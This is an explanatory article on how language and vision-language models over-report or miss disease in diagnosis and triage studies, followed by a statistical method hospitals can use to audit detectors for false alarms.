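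The heart case also shows that a high estimate need not come from a high prior. GPT-4's estimate before the test was 3%, which was within the reference range. Its estimate after a positive result was 69%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, whereas the reference ranges imply 2 to 3. The second estimate gave the test result far too much weight, and correcting the prior would not have fixed that. In the urine case, the question described the patient as having a urinary tract infection, and GPT-4's answer probably relied on that description. The fifth case was a calculation with hypothetical numbers. GPT-4's median answer of 2% was correct, while the clinicians' median was 95%.

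Models did worse on a larger test with real patients than on the five short cases. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, the records of 660 hospital patients and asked how likely each diagnosis was. Of these patients, 43% had sepsis, 16% had an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% had heart failure. The models' probabilities ranked patients hardly better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.51.

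For heart failure, the average gap between Llama's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.77. Only 11% of patients had heart failure, so a gap that large must be almost entirely overestimation. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the gap fell to 0.01. If the gap came from a prevalence learned in training, one extra detail should not nearly eliminate it, so the wording of the prompt must have had a large effect. The template also described every patient as "getting worse", which suggests disease.

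### How a prompt supplies a prior

A doctor who knows where a patient comes from can use that knowledge to set a prior probability for each disease. Suppose a scan's findings are 20 times as likely with a certain rare disease as with a common one. If the patient comes from a family doctor's practice, where the common disease is 100 times as frequent, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the common disease. If the case comes from a quiz whose editor chose the two diseases equally often, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the rare one.

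Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested whether telling a model where cases come from changes its diagnoses. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the patient histories and image descriptions from 322 quiz cases in the journal *Radiology*, and counted an answer as correct if any of its three suggested diagnoses was right. Without added context, the model got 64.9% of the cases right. Accuracy rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases and deceptive look-alikes are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt described a patient visiting a primary care clinic.

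In one case, a woman with a contraceptive coil, the correct diagnosis was actinomycosis, an uncommon bacterial infection. The model suggested pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis and bowel cancer when it had no context, but put actinomycosis first when given the quiz prompt.

The lower accuracy with the primary care prompt is not a defect in the model, because the prompt misstated where these cases came from, and favouring common diseases would usually be correct for real patients in primary care. Fukushima and colleagues tested one model with one run per prompt, and the published cases may have been in its training data. With the quiz prompt, accuracy on the first-choice diagnosis alone rose from 57.8% to 60.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a prompt can change which disease a model names, but because every quiz case has a diagnosis, it could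 not test whether a prompt makes a model more likely to report that nothing is wrong.

### False findings on normal X-rays

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested that directly with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They gave six models 856 chest X-rays from one institution, including 153 normal ones. For each X-ray, they used three separate prompts to request a description of all visible findings, a judgment on whether a particular finding was present, and a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain a patient's condition. A program then searched the responses for 12 kinds of finding, ignoring any described as absent.

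| Model | Responses with a false finding, normal X-rays | Responses with any error, X-rays with one finding |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 78.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 66.5% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 66.5% |

An error on an X-ray with one finding can be either a missed finding or a false one. Gemini 3 Flash had the most false findings on normal X-rays but tied for the fewest errors on these abnormal ones, so the models may differ partly in their threshold for reporting a finding. Unlike the other five models, BiomedCLIP writes no text and reports a finding only if the image is similar enough to that finding's label. It reported few false findings but missed many real ones.

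Two of the three prompts imply that there is something to report. A model that follows the instruction "Provide a differential diagnosis based on this image" will name diseases even if the X-ray is normal, and the program will count them as false findings. A radiologist who had to list possible diseases for every normal X-ray would also score badly. Across all the X-rays, this prompt led to errors in 96.5% to 98.8% of responses from the five models that write text.

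The yes/no questions avoid this problem but have too few negative cases, since the finding was present in 79% of them. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" to almost everything, which gave them error rates of 20.8% and 20.9%, the lowest of the six models. Wang and Li recommend yes/no questions as an easy way to reduce errors, but these low rates mostly reflect the shortage of negative cases. Qwen2-VL tended to answer "no" instead. It correctly answered "no" for 88.8% of the absent findings but "yes" for only 20.8% of those present.

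Wang and Li suggest that training collections contain too many abnormal reports, but they did not examine any training data. Their results for individual findings offer some indirect support. The models most often falsely reported common findings, such as shadows in the lung ("lung opacity", 29.6%) and fluid around it (28.2%), and most often missed rare ones, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of collapsed lungs. This pattern would arise if the models had learned how often each finding appears in reports. It could also arise because "lung opacity" is a vague term that fits many shadows, and because a fracture can be hard to see on a chest X-ray.

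The study also reports that the most dangerous errors were concentrated on normal X-rays. This result is much less reliable, because a Gemini model judged the severity. Two members of the research team checked 210 responses and found 38 without errors, and the model had reported an error in 34 of those. Wang and Li attribute the poor agreement to the small number of error-free responses, but a model that flags nine in ten of them is itself over-detecting errors. The false-finding rates in the table come from the keyword search. In a similar check, 97.6% of the cases it flagged were correct.

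Models raised similar false alarms in a test that had little to do with disease. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 vision-language models grids of four or nine medical images. The models had to find the image that did not belong, such as a flipped scan or an abdomen among chests, or report that all the images matched. All the images matched in 705 of the 1,880 tasks. The models got between 2.9% and 64.1% of these right, compared with 95.7% for a human expert. Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored lowest on these tasks, was right in 68.9% of the tasks that contained an odd image.

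When a model reports a mismatch among four matching chest X-rays, a tendency to accept the premise that there is something to find explains the error better than a shortage of healthy patients in the training data. Further training on medicine did not reliably help. MedGemma 1.5 had the highest score on the matching grids, but Fleming-8B, another medical model, scored 5.3%. The answer format also mattered, as MedGemma 1.5 was right 86.1% of the time when it could write the position of the odd image freely and 23.6% when it had to choose from a list.

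### Models that miss disease instead

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in 13 language models. The researchers gave the models measurements from each patient's first day in intensive care and asked whether the patient had a particular diagnosis. The models correctly rejected the diagnosis for 69% to 85% of patients who did not have it, but recognized it in only 23% to 50% of those who did. Yu and colleagues call this a bias towards "healthy" predictions.

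"Healthy" is misleading here, because all these people were in intensive care and merely lacked the diagnosis in question. The researchers chose many of them because they resembled a patient who had it. So the result does not show that the models would recognize a person with nothing wrong, though it fits the idea that a model trained on sick patients would learn that any one disease is usually absent.

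GPT-4o had the best figures in the study, but it still missed half of the cases (a sensitivity of 50%) and raised too many false alarms, with a false-positive rate of 15%. Among 1,000 patients with a 2% prevalence, it would raise 10 correct alerts and 147 false ones. All these rates need some caution because the study's description of its basic task does not match its results. Yu and colleagues write that the task contains mostly negatives, but the models' accuracy on it was only 26% to 56%, lower than one would expect if they correctly rejected most negatives.

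In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026), several models missed every case of a dangerous condition. The study used yes/no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, with 432 positive and 432 negative cases for each, so an accurate model would answer "yes" about half the time.

| Model | "Yes" answers overall | Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) detected | Air around the lung (pneumothorax) detected |
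|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.3% | 94.7% | 37.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 48.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 14.7% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax, which can kill within hours. They also missed all 432 cases in a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand, so faulty labels cannot explain these misses. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times as large detected 4.4% of the cases in the first collection.

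Whether these models tended to over-report or miss disease varied with the finding and the source of the images. MedGemma missed most cases of pneumothorax but reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays without it. HuatuoGPT-Vision reported atelectasis about equally often whether it was present or not. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports that MedGemma marked no finding as present in 21,862 judgments on another collection, PadChest.

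### Triage errors in both directions

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on questions such as how urgently a patient needs care, known as triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately.

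ChatGPT Health drew attention for recommending care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), but it also recommended care that was too urgent in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) to cases that patients could manage at home. Most of these 83 recommendations were one level too urgent, and none was to go to the emergency department. Such over-triage fell from 95% to 34% when the prompt included test results and examination findings that were evidence against serious disease.

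The emergency figure comes from only four written cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The model made no such errors on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that both the mildest and the most urgent cases may be under-represented in the training data. That would shift answers towards the middle of the scale, whereas a shortage of healthy patients alone would shift them all towards more urgent care.

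The answer format can also produce under-triage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergencies in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models answered freely and 21% if they chose from four letters.

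All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage recommended prompt care, typically the same day. Many told the patient to check something and go to the emergency department if the result was bad. Two language models had to reduce each plan to a single letter, and they chose the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma cases needed the emergency department, as the original study had judged. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not overturn the original finding. But the results do make 51.6% a poor estimate of how often people with emergencies would receive dangerous advice.

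*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent models on questions about breathing problems and found fewer triage errors than the ChatGPT Health study. Each model gave 150 responses. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of them and too urgent in 5.3%. The figures were 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. None of the three had a strong bias towards disease. The two studies used different cases, so the lower rates do not measure progress between models. The questions also came from people with symptoms, so the results cannot show how often the models would find disease in healthy people.

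### Useful information, wrong threshold

A model may contain the information needed for a good decision and still give one answer, "yes" or "no", far too often. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, using four models and the records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. They asked each model to classify each woman's risk as high or low. They also fitted a simple classifier to the numbers inside each model to see whether those numbers distinguished the women who developed diabetes from those who did not.

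The internal numbers separated the two groups with an AUROC of up to 0.83, about as well as standard prediction methods. The models' answers made poor use of this. When the prompt did not mention the costs of errors, the models classified most of the women who stayed healthy as high-risk:

| Model | Women with diabetes flagged | Women without diabetes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% |
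| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |

These rates do not prove that the models overestimated anyone's probability of diabetes. The prompt did not define "high", and many people would call a 20% risk of diabetes high. Flagging half of the healthy women could be reasonable if missing a case were harmful enough.

The researchers therefore told the models how serious each error was, for example that missing a future case was 20 times as serious as a false alarm, or the reverse, and varied the ratio and the wording. The models should answer "high" more often when missed cases become more serious, and less often when false alarms do. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test when the ratio rose from 2 to 20. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both models failed with the two paraphrases. In most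 of the other combinations, a larger number moved the answers in the same direction whichever error it described. Stating the relative seriousness of errors is therefore an unreliable way to set these models' threshold.

Other studies also found that models contained information their answers did not reflect. Gao and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the internal numbers of their two models. It predicted sepsis almost as well as one trained on the original records, although the models' stated probabilities were nearly useless. Kale and Bajwa trained similar classifiers on the two models that never reported pneumothorax, and these reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75 on the collection that radiologists had outlined. These results show only that the information is present, because a classifier trained on labelled cases can find patterns that the model does not use.

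Lowering the threshold can reduce the number of missed cases, but it also produces more false positives. Yu and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to the point where the false-positive rate equals the share of missed cases. GPT-4o's sensitivity rose from 52% to 65%, so it would still miss 35% of cases and would also flag 35% of the patients without the diagnosis. Wang and Li obtained the opposite shift by requiring more of their six models to agree. When one model was enough to report a finding, the combined system reported 32.9% of the absent findings and missed 12.4% of the real ones. Requiring three models to agree reduced the false findings to 5.4% but raised the missed ones to 53.0%.

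### Which causes fit the evidence

Yes/no answers alone cannot distinguish a high implied prevalence from a low threshold. If a model follows Bayes' rule with an implied prevalence π and a threshold t, it answers "yes" when

ln LR(x) > logit t − logit π

Raising the implied prevalence produces exactly the same answers as lowering the threshold by the same amount in log odds. So when a model reports too much disease, it may have learned from too many sick patients, its developers may have trained it to be cautious, or the prompt may have suggested that disease was present.

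The evidence is strongest for the prompt, because researchers changed it while keeping the model and the cases the same. Changing the description of the setting changed Claude's diagnoses, and adding one detail nearly eliminated Llama's overestimate of heart failure. In Kale and Bajwa's study, making HuatuoGPT-Vision answer in one word raised the share of lung nodules it detected from 0.2% to 79.2%. False alarms rose by about as much, so the new prompt made the model more likely to answer "yes" but no better at recognizing nodules.

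There is also good evidence that later training affects how often a model reports disease. After the main training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, to be helpful and cautious, or to specialize in a field. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet Lingshu answered "yes" more than three times as often and detected two thirds of the pneumothorax cases that HuatuoGPT-Vision missed. Their shared starting point cannot explain that difference. But their developers used different data and methods, so the comparison does not show whether the mix of healthy and sick patients was responsible.

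Caution may explain some unnecessary referrals. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognized all five emergencies but recommended overly urgent care for a kidney infection. Their explanations mentioned warning signs of serious infection and the possibility of sepsis. A model can correctly estimate that sepsis is unlikely and still recommend urgent care because missing it could do great harm. However, this was one case, and a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer.

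The mix of patients in the original training data is a plausible cause of these errors, but the evidence for it is indirect. It could explain why GPT-4's estimates are high, why models invent common findings and miss rare ones, and why they report too much when asked for all findings yet often reject a named diagnosis. But Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" to nearly every question about a named finding, which this explanation does not predict. The claim that general-purpose models are biased toward reporting disease is wrong for several of the models tested. A narrower claim, that a model's implied prevalence for each disease partly follows how often the disease appears in its training data, is consistent with most of the results but untested.

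### The experiment that would test the training data

None of these studies of false alarms and missed disease varied the training data. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) did so to study a different question. It compared models trained on a health collection of 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with models trained on two general collections, and found different patterns in how readily they would prescribe opioids to different demographic groups. The collections differed in many ways, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of including healthy patients.

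A better test would start with one open model and continue its training on several versions of the same medical collection. Every version would contain the same sick patients, but the number of healthy patients would vary so that 90%, 50% or 10% of all patients were sick. Researchers could add ordinary text to keep the total amount of training equal. They would then give only half of the models the usual later training for helpfulness and caution.

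All the models would assess the same consecutive hospital patients, including many without disease. Doctors would need to confirm the diagnoses without seeing the models' answers, and to check a random sample of the patients nobody suspected of being ill. Some prompts would contain an open question, some would contain a question about one disease, and some would state the local prevalence. The models would give probabilities as well as yes/no answers, so the researchers could tell whether a false positive came from an inflated probability or a low threshold.

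If a general-purpose model learns prevalence from its training cases the way a purpose-built detector does, raising the share of sick patients in those cases from 50% to 90% should raise its log odds that a patient is ill by ln 9, or about 2.2. A patient who got a 10% probability of illness from the model trained on 50% sick patients would get 50% from the one trained on 90%, and the AUROC would hardly change. If later training removed this difference, that training would matter more than the original mix. If stating the local prevalence in the prompt removed it, a hospital could correct the error without retraining. A lower AUROC in the model trained on few healthy patients would be more serious, because it would mean the model had failed to learn what normal looks like.

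## How to audit a detector for over-detection

Most hospitals cannot retrain the models they use, so they cannot run that experiment. They can still test a detector on their own cases and compare its errors with what the developers disclose about the training data. This audit can measure how many false alarms the detector raises and often narrows down the cause.

### Describe the population of use

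The first step is to write down which cases the detector will process, how many are likely to be positive, what the negatives may have instead, and what happens after an alert. For the embolism detector at Gustave Roussy, an auditor might write that the cases are routine follow-up CT scans of cancer patients, that about 1.3% show an embolism, and that some of the others show image artefacts or prominent lymph nodes. The auditor would add that a radiologist reads every scan and that an alert only moves a scan up the queue.

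The description should also state how many false alarms the hospital would accept to catch one more positive case. Without that number, auditors can't judge whether there are too many false alarms. They should finish the description before they see any results, or they may be tempted to decide that the cases behind the false alarms fell outside the intended use.

### Trace where the cases came from

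Next, auditors find out where the positive and negative cases in the training and test data came from, which patients the developers excluded, what happened to doubtful cases, and who received the reference-standard test.

Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, set out 15 principles for testing AI in screening programmes. They recommend using images from consecutive or randomly chosen patients at several centres. If the disease is too rare for that, they suggest keeping every positive from a consecutive series and drawing negatives at random from the same series. A random draw preserves the mix of negatives on average, though a small sample may contain few of the rarer kinds.

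They also advise against removing cases on which experts disagree. Many of these are borderline or look-alike cases, so removing them makes a detector look better. In the study behind CINA-iPE's clearance, half of the 16 false positives were scans of this sort.

Automatic quality checks can remove difficult cases too. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023) describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. The app with the stricter image check seems more accurate because some of the photographs it rejects are good pictures of hard cases. Chen and colleagues, statisticians at the FDA, advise reporting the rejected cases and recalculating accuracy as if the detector had got them all wrong. Suppose a quality check rejects 100 of 2,000 negative scans and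 the detector flags 57 of the other 1,900. The false-positive rate is 3% without the rejected scans and 7.9% if they all count as false positives.

The test cases must also be new to the detector. Chalkidou and colleagues point out that in a screening programme, a person's old images may be in the training set and their latest ones in the test set. They also recommend testing only a few versions of a detector on any one test set, since the best of many versions may score well by luck.

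### What the appraisal tools cover

Researchers have published several checklists for this step. Reviewers use the *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist* to assess whether a study enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design and inappropriate exclusions, and set its threshold in advance. They also check whether every patient received the same reference standard and was included in the analysis.

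QUADAS-3 succeeded it in February 2026. Two of the main changes listed by the University of Bristol help with an audit. Reviewers now describe an ideal trial of the test and compare the real study with it, which is easy once they have written down the population the test is meant for. They also judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of judging the study as a whole. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that a study may need separate judgments for different diseases or test settings.

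*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a similar tool for models that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. It has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Reviewers rate the two separately because researchers can test a bad model well, or test a good model so poorly that it looks better or worse than it is. In two of the questions, reviewers check whether the developers recalibrated the model after balancing its training data, and whether the researchers tested it on data that had not been balanced.

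STARD lists what authors should report about a study of a diagnostic test. A *completed STARD checklist* includes the severity of disease among the positives and the alternative diagnoses among the negatives. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published an extended version, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in September 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI adds the origin of the data, the labelling procedure, preprocessing and evaluation on outside data. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the length of STARD-AI may discourage researchers from using it.

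STARD calls for the number of negatives with each alternative diagnosis, but not for the false-positive rate within each of those groups. None of the 34 questions in PROBAST+AI covers that rate or mentions the wording of a prompt. A good rating means that readers can trust a study's figures, but those figures may still describe a detector with too many false alarms.

Automated audits mostly address a different risk. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a language-model agent that alters test images to imitate conditions in a new clinic, such as different lighting, zoom or compression. Modest changes in brightness lowered the sensitivity of a well-known melanoma classifier from 0.59 to 0.47. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under 50 cents, so it is worth running. But brightening a photograph of a harmless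 mole does not turn it into an example of a different skin disease, so such changes cannot supply the kinds of negatives that a test set lacks.

### Count false alarms by kind of negative

The central test runs the detector on consecutive, unselected negatives from the population it will be used on, at the threshold staff will use. Reviewers confirm that each case is negative and record what it has instead. To avoid diagnostic review bias, they should not know which cases the detector flagged.

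In this invented example, a hospital tests a detector on 2,000 negatives. Reviewers classify 300 as look-alikes and the rest as clean, meaning nothing in them resembles the disease.

| Kind of negative | Cases | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,700 | 34 | 2% |
| Look-alike | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| All | 2,000 | 124 | 6.2% |

Look-alikes make up 15% of the negatives and cause 73% of the false alarms. If look-alikes made up only 5% of the negatives in the developer's test set, the same detector would have a false-positive rate there of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. The developer's 3.4% and the hospital's 6.2% can therefore both be correct.

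Auditors can use the same weighted sum to compare two hospitals. They take the false-positive rate for each kind of negative at one hospital and weight it by the other hospital's mix. If the result matches the second hospital's overall false-positive rate, the mix of negatives is enough to explain the difference between the hospitals. If it does not, the detector's false-positive rate on at least one kind of negative must differ between the hospitals, perhaps because their scanners differ.

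### How many negatives are enough

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n negatives without an alarm, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 300 negatives, the bound is 1%.

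A 1% bound on the false-positive rate is weak when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 100,000 cases include 100 positives and 99,900 negatives. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector raises 999 false alarms, so even if it catches every positive, ten out of eleven alerts are false. For a detector with 90% sensitivity to be right in at least half of its alerts, its false-positive rate must be below about 0.09%. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 3,300 negatives with no false alarms.

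A good detector would often fail that test by chance. One with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 19% chance of raising no alarm on 3,300 negatives. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one alarm, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten. On 20,000 negatives this detector would raise about ten alarms, which gives a bound of 17/20,000, or 0.085%, and that is just low enough.

The rule also applies to each kind of negative separately. If 5% of 300 negatives are look-alikes, the test contains 15 of them, and a detector that flags none of those 15 could still flag up to 18% of look-alikes in use. Ten scans of one patient provide less evidence than one scan from each of ten patients, because scans of the same patient are not independent. Few researchers plan for this. Chalkidou and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which only 2 of 171 papers on AI in medical imaging included a sample-size estimate.

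### Check the probabilities

If the detector gives probabilities, auditors can check its calibration with a logistic regression of the true status on the predicted probability p, as Chen and colleagues describe:

logit P(positive) = a + b × logit p

The calibration slope is b. Auditors usually estimate the calibration intercept separately, by fixing b at 1 and fitting only a. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average.

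If a wrong implied prevalence is the only fault, the slope is close to 1 and the intercept equals the constant in the prior-shift correction, which is −3.89 for a model trained at 50% and used at 2%. An intercept of −5 would leave about −1.1 unexplained, which could come from training negatives that were too easy, a local scanner, or a stricter definition of the disease.

Even a small audit can detect a large shift. With 20 positives, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept extends at least 0.44 in each direction, which is wide but far smaller than a shift of 3.89.

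The average predicted risk can be right even when the predictions for particular groups are wrong, so auditors should repeat the check among cases that look alike, such as all scans with a shadow beside an artery. Each group must include the positive cases, which in this example are the shadows that turned out to be clots. If a group included only negatives, any predicted risk above zero would seem too high.

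### Recalculate at several prevalences

Auditors can use one set of labelled cases to see how the detector would perform at different prevalences, by giving positives and negatives different weights. Only precision changes, provided that the detector judges each case on its own. If the invented detector has a sensitivity of 90%, the results are:

| Prevalence | Precision with 15% look-alikes | Precision with 5% look-alikes |
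|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 10% | 62% | 75% |
| 2% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

At 50% prevalence, the shortage of look-alikes barely affects precision, so a developer who looks only at precision in a balanced test set could easily overlook it. At 2% prevalence, a hospital that expected 35 of every 100 alerts to be correct would get 23.

The hospital can then compare its actual precision with the precision expected at its own prevalence. If they agree, the rarity of positive cases explains why so many alerts are false. If the actual precision is much lower, the detector is flagging a larger share of negatives or missing a larger share of positives than it did in the test.

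Some systems process several cases at once, such as a language model that receives twenty patient records in one prompt. The other records might change the system's answer for each case, so auditors should test the same negatives in batches with many positives and in batches with few.

### Extra tests for language models

A prompt can change a language model's diagnosis, as the experiment with quiz cases showed. Auditors can measure this effect by submitting the same record several times and changing only the stated prevalence. Raising it from 2% to 50% should add 3.89 to the log odds of the model's estimate. Suppose the estimate is 30% when the prompt gives a prevalence of 2%, and 80% when it gives 50%. The log odds have risen by 2.23, which is 57% of the correct amount. If the stated prevalence had no effect, this figure would be 0%.

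A number makes a cleaner test than the name of a clinic. In a specialist clinic, most patients without the disease have conditions that resemble it, so the same finding can be weaker evidence there than in general practice. A model that accounts for this should not add the full 3.89.

Auditors can also take a record in which one result settles the diagnosis, replace that result with a normal one and leave everything else unchanged. The model's probability of disease should fall to the level for similar patients with a normal result. If the model still reports the disease, its answer depends on something else, such as the wording of the question, a high implied prevalence or an irrelevant detail. The COVID-19 detectors that could still identify an X-ray's source with most of the lungs blacked out had this kind of fault.

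Replacing a test result is better than deleting it, because a missing result may suggest that the doctor saw no reason to order the test. Similarly, blacking out part of an X-ray may cause errors if the model's training images had no black rectangles.

Auditors can estimate a model's implied prevalence directly by asking how likely an embolism is on a routine follow-up scan, without giving any information about the patient. The answer may not match the prevalence implied by the model's yes/no answers, so both are worth testing, using several wordings and running each prompt several times.

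### From pattern to cause

| Pattern | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Precision is low, but sensitivity and the false-positive rate match the test | Positives are rare | Leave the detector alone, or add a second test for flagged cases |
| Ranking is intact, and risks are too high throughout | Implied prevalence is too high | Correct for prevalence, or recalibrate on local cases |
| Risks are accurate, but the detector flags many cases with a low risk | Threshold is too low for this use | Choose a threshold from the harm of each error |
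| False alarms cluster in a few kinds of negatives | Training lacked those kinds, or the input cannot distinguish them | Train on more of them, or add another input or test |
| False alarms follow a scanner, ward or hospital | Detector learned where cases came from | Retrain with positives and negatives from the same sources |
| Risks are accurate for patients whom doctors chose to verify, but too high in a random sample of the others | Doctors verified patients for reasons the model cannot see | Verify a random sample and retrain with weights |
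| Experts who have not seen the detector's answers agree with its "false" alarms | Reference labels are wrong | Correct the labels and repeat the audit |
| A language model's answers change with the wording while the evidence stays the same | Prompt suggests that disease is present | Fix the wording, state the local prevalence and recalibrate |

If a detector shows several of these patterns at once, it makes sense to correct the labels first, since every other measurement depends on them. The next steps are to retrain on look-alikes, recalibrate, and then set the threshold. A hospital that chose its threshold before recalibrating would have to choose it again, because recalibration changes what every score means.

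### Where an audit cannot decide

As with the language models, an auditor cannot tell from yes/no answers alone whether over-detection comes from a high implied prevalence or a low threshold. The developer may be able to settle this by providing the underlying scores.

A uniform shift in the scores is also ambiguous, because it can come from a wrong implied prevalence or from a local scanner that makes every image look slightly more like the training positives. Subtracting a constant corrects the shift in either case, but if the scanner caused it, the correction will be wrong once the hospital replaces that scanner.

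When false alarms cluster among look-alikes, auditors can ask experts to classify the same cases from the same input. If radiologists can tell the lymph nodes from the clots, the scan contains the necessary information, and more training examples are likely to help. If they cannot, more examples might still help, because a model may detect differences that people miss, but auditors would have to retrain the model to find out.

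Some disputed labels cannot be resolved. If two radiologists disagree about a shadow and no better test exists, auditors can only calculate the false-positive rate under each reading and report both.

### An audit at three institutions

*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, published in August 2026, illustrates several of these difficulties. The researchers asked three models whether each of six findings was present in X-rays from three institutions. The MIMIC-CXR collection comes from an American intensive-care population, OpenI from routine outpatients in the United States, and PadChest from a Spanish regional hospital. Most of the results concern two of the models, MedGemma and CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays.

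CheXagent gave 56 more false positives per hundred negative X-rays at MIMIC-CXR than at OpenI for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (a difference in rates of 0.556, 95% confidence interval 0.395 to 0.714). Its false-positive rates for the other five findings were also higher at MIMIC-CXR. For fluid in the lungs, the difference was 0.262. MedGemma's difference for atelectasis was 0.261, but one of the two rates came from only 18 negative X-rays, so the confidence interval is wide (0.042 to 0.487).

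Intensive-care patients probably include more look-alikes, which could explain part of the gap, and the labels could explain another part. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers counted a finding only if its label was definitely "present" or "absent". This rule removed 79% of MedGemma's usable answers at MIMIC-CXR, mostly because the labels were uncertain or the reports did not mention the finding, but none at the other two institutions. A radiologist may be more likely to write "no atelectasis" when something on the X-ray suggested it, and if so, the remaining negatives at MIMIC-CXR were unusually difficult.

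The researchers conclude that they cannot separate the effects of case mix, imaging and labels. But labels are unlikely to explain everything, because MedGemma and CheXagent were tested on the same images and labels, and their errors rose in different places. Of the 17 differences in false-positive rate that were statistically significant for at least one model, only six were significant for both.

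On PadChest, these two models made the opposite error and missed nearly all the positives. MedGemma reported no findings. CheXagent missed every positive case of five findings and 89% of enlarged hearts. On MIMIC-CXR, it had missed only 8% to 44% of positives, depending on the finding. The researchers then asked CheXagent about one finding at a time and recorded how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". Ranking the PadChest cases by these scores gave an AUROC of 0.692, so the model had extracted some useful information that its original answers did not reflect.

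The models' answers also depended on the form of the question. MedGemma did report findings on PadChest when it got a separate yes/no question about each. The third model, LLaVA-Med, reported every finding absent in 60,070 answers to one form of question and every finding present in its answers to the other. An audit of a language model therefore applies only to the prompt the auditors used.

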